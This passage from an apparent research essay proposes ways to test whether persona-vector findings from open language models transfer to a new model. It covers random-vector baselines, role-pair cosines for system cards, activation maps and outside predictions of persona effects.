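One trait is enough to test method transfer. The developer could build a vector for it from about 100 prompts, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for each of their vectors, then steer the model with it and with 19 random vectors of the same length. If the trait vector were no better than the random ones, it would have only a one-in-20 chance of producing the highest trait score. If the model reasons before answering, it would be worth building one vector from the reasoning and another from the final answer, in case they differ.

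Testing whether the structure transfers requires more characters, but it doesn't require a map between models. Yoo and colleagues reproduced the published English axis in Qwen with just 30 roles and 50 questions. Thirty roles form 435 pairs. The developer could subtract the average role from each one, compute the cosine for every pair, and compare the results with those from several open models. A reasonable standard is that the new model should agree with the open models about as well as they agree with one another, ideally on two independently written sets of prompts.

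The developer could publish those 435 cosines in the system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model. The cosines show how the characters are arranged relative to each other, but not where any direction lies in the activation space, so nobody could use them to steer the model. Outsiders could compare them with the corresponding cosines from any open model, though they would have to trust the developer's measurements unless an auditor repeated them.

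The test for direction transfer takes the most work. The developer would run the same assistant conversations through an open model and the new one, fit a map from the open model's activations to the new model's, and use it to transfer a persona vector. The developer should then compare the transferred vector with the new model's own vector for the same trait, and with random vectors sent through the same map, at equal levels of side effects. Developers are least likely to run this test because extracting a vector directly from the new model is simpler.

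Outsiders can run a version of the test for effect transfer by measuring persona effects in several open models, writing down predictions for the new model, and only then querying it. If the company does not provide answer probabilities, outsiders can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. With 100 answers per prompt and an even split between two options, the uncertainty in a persona effect is about 0.28 in log odds, well below the typical prediction error of about 1 that Zhou and colleagues found in OLMo-3.

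The developer can run a stricter version because it also has the model from before post-training. It can use that model's rescaled effects as a baseline, as Zhou and colleagues did. An outsider's predictions could look successful and still be worse than that baseline.
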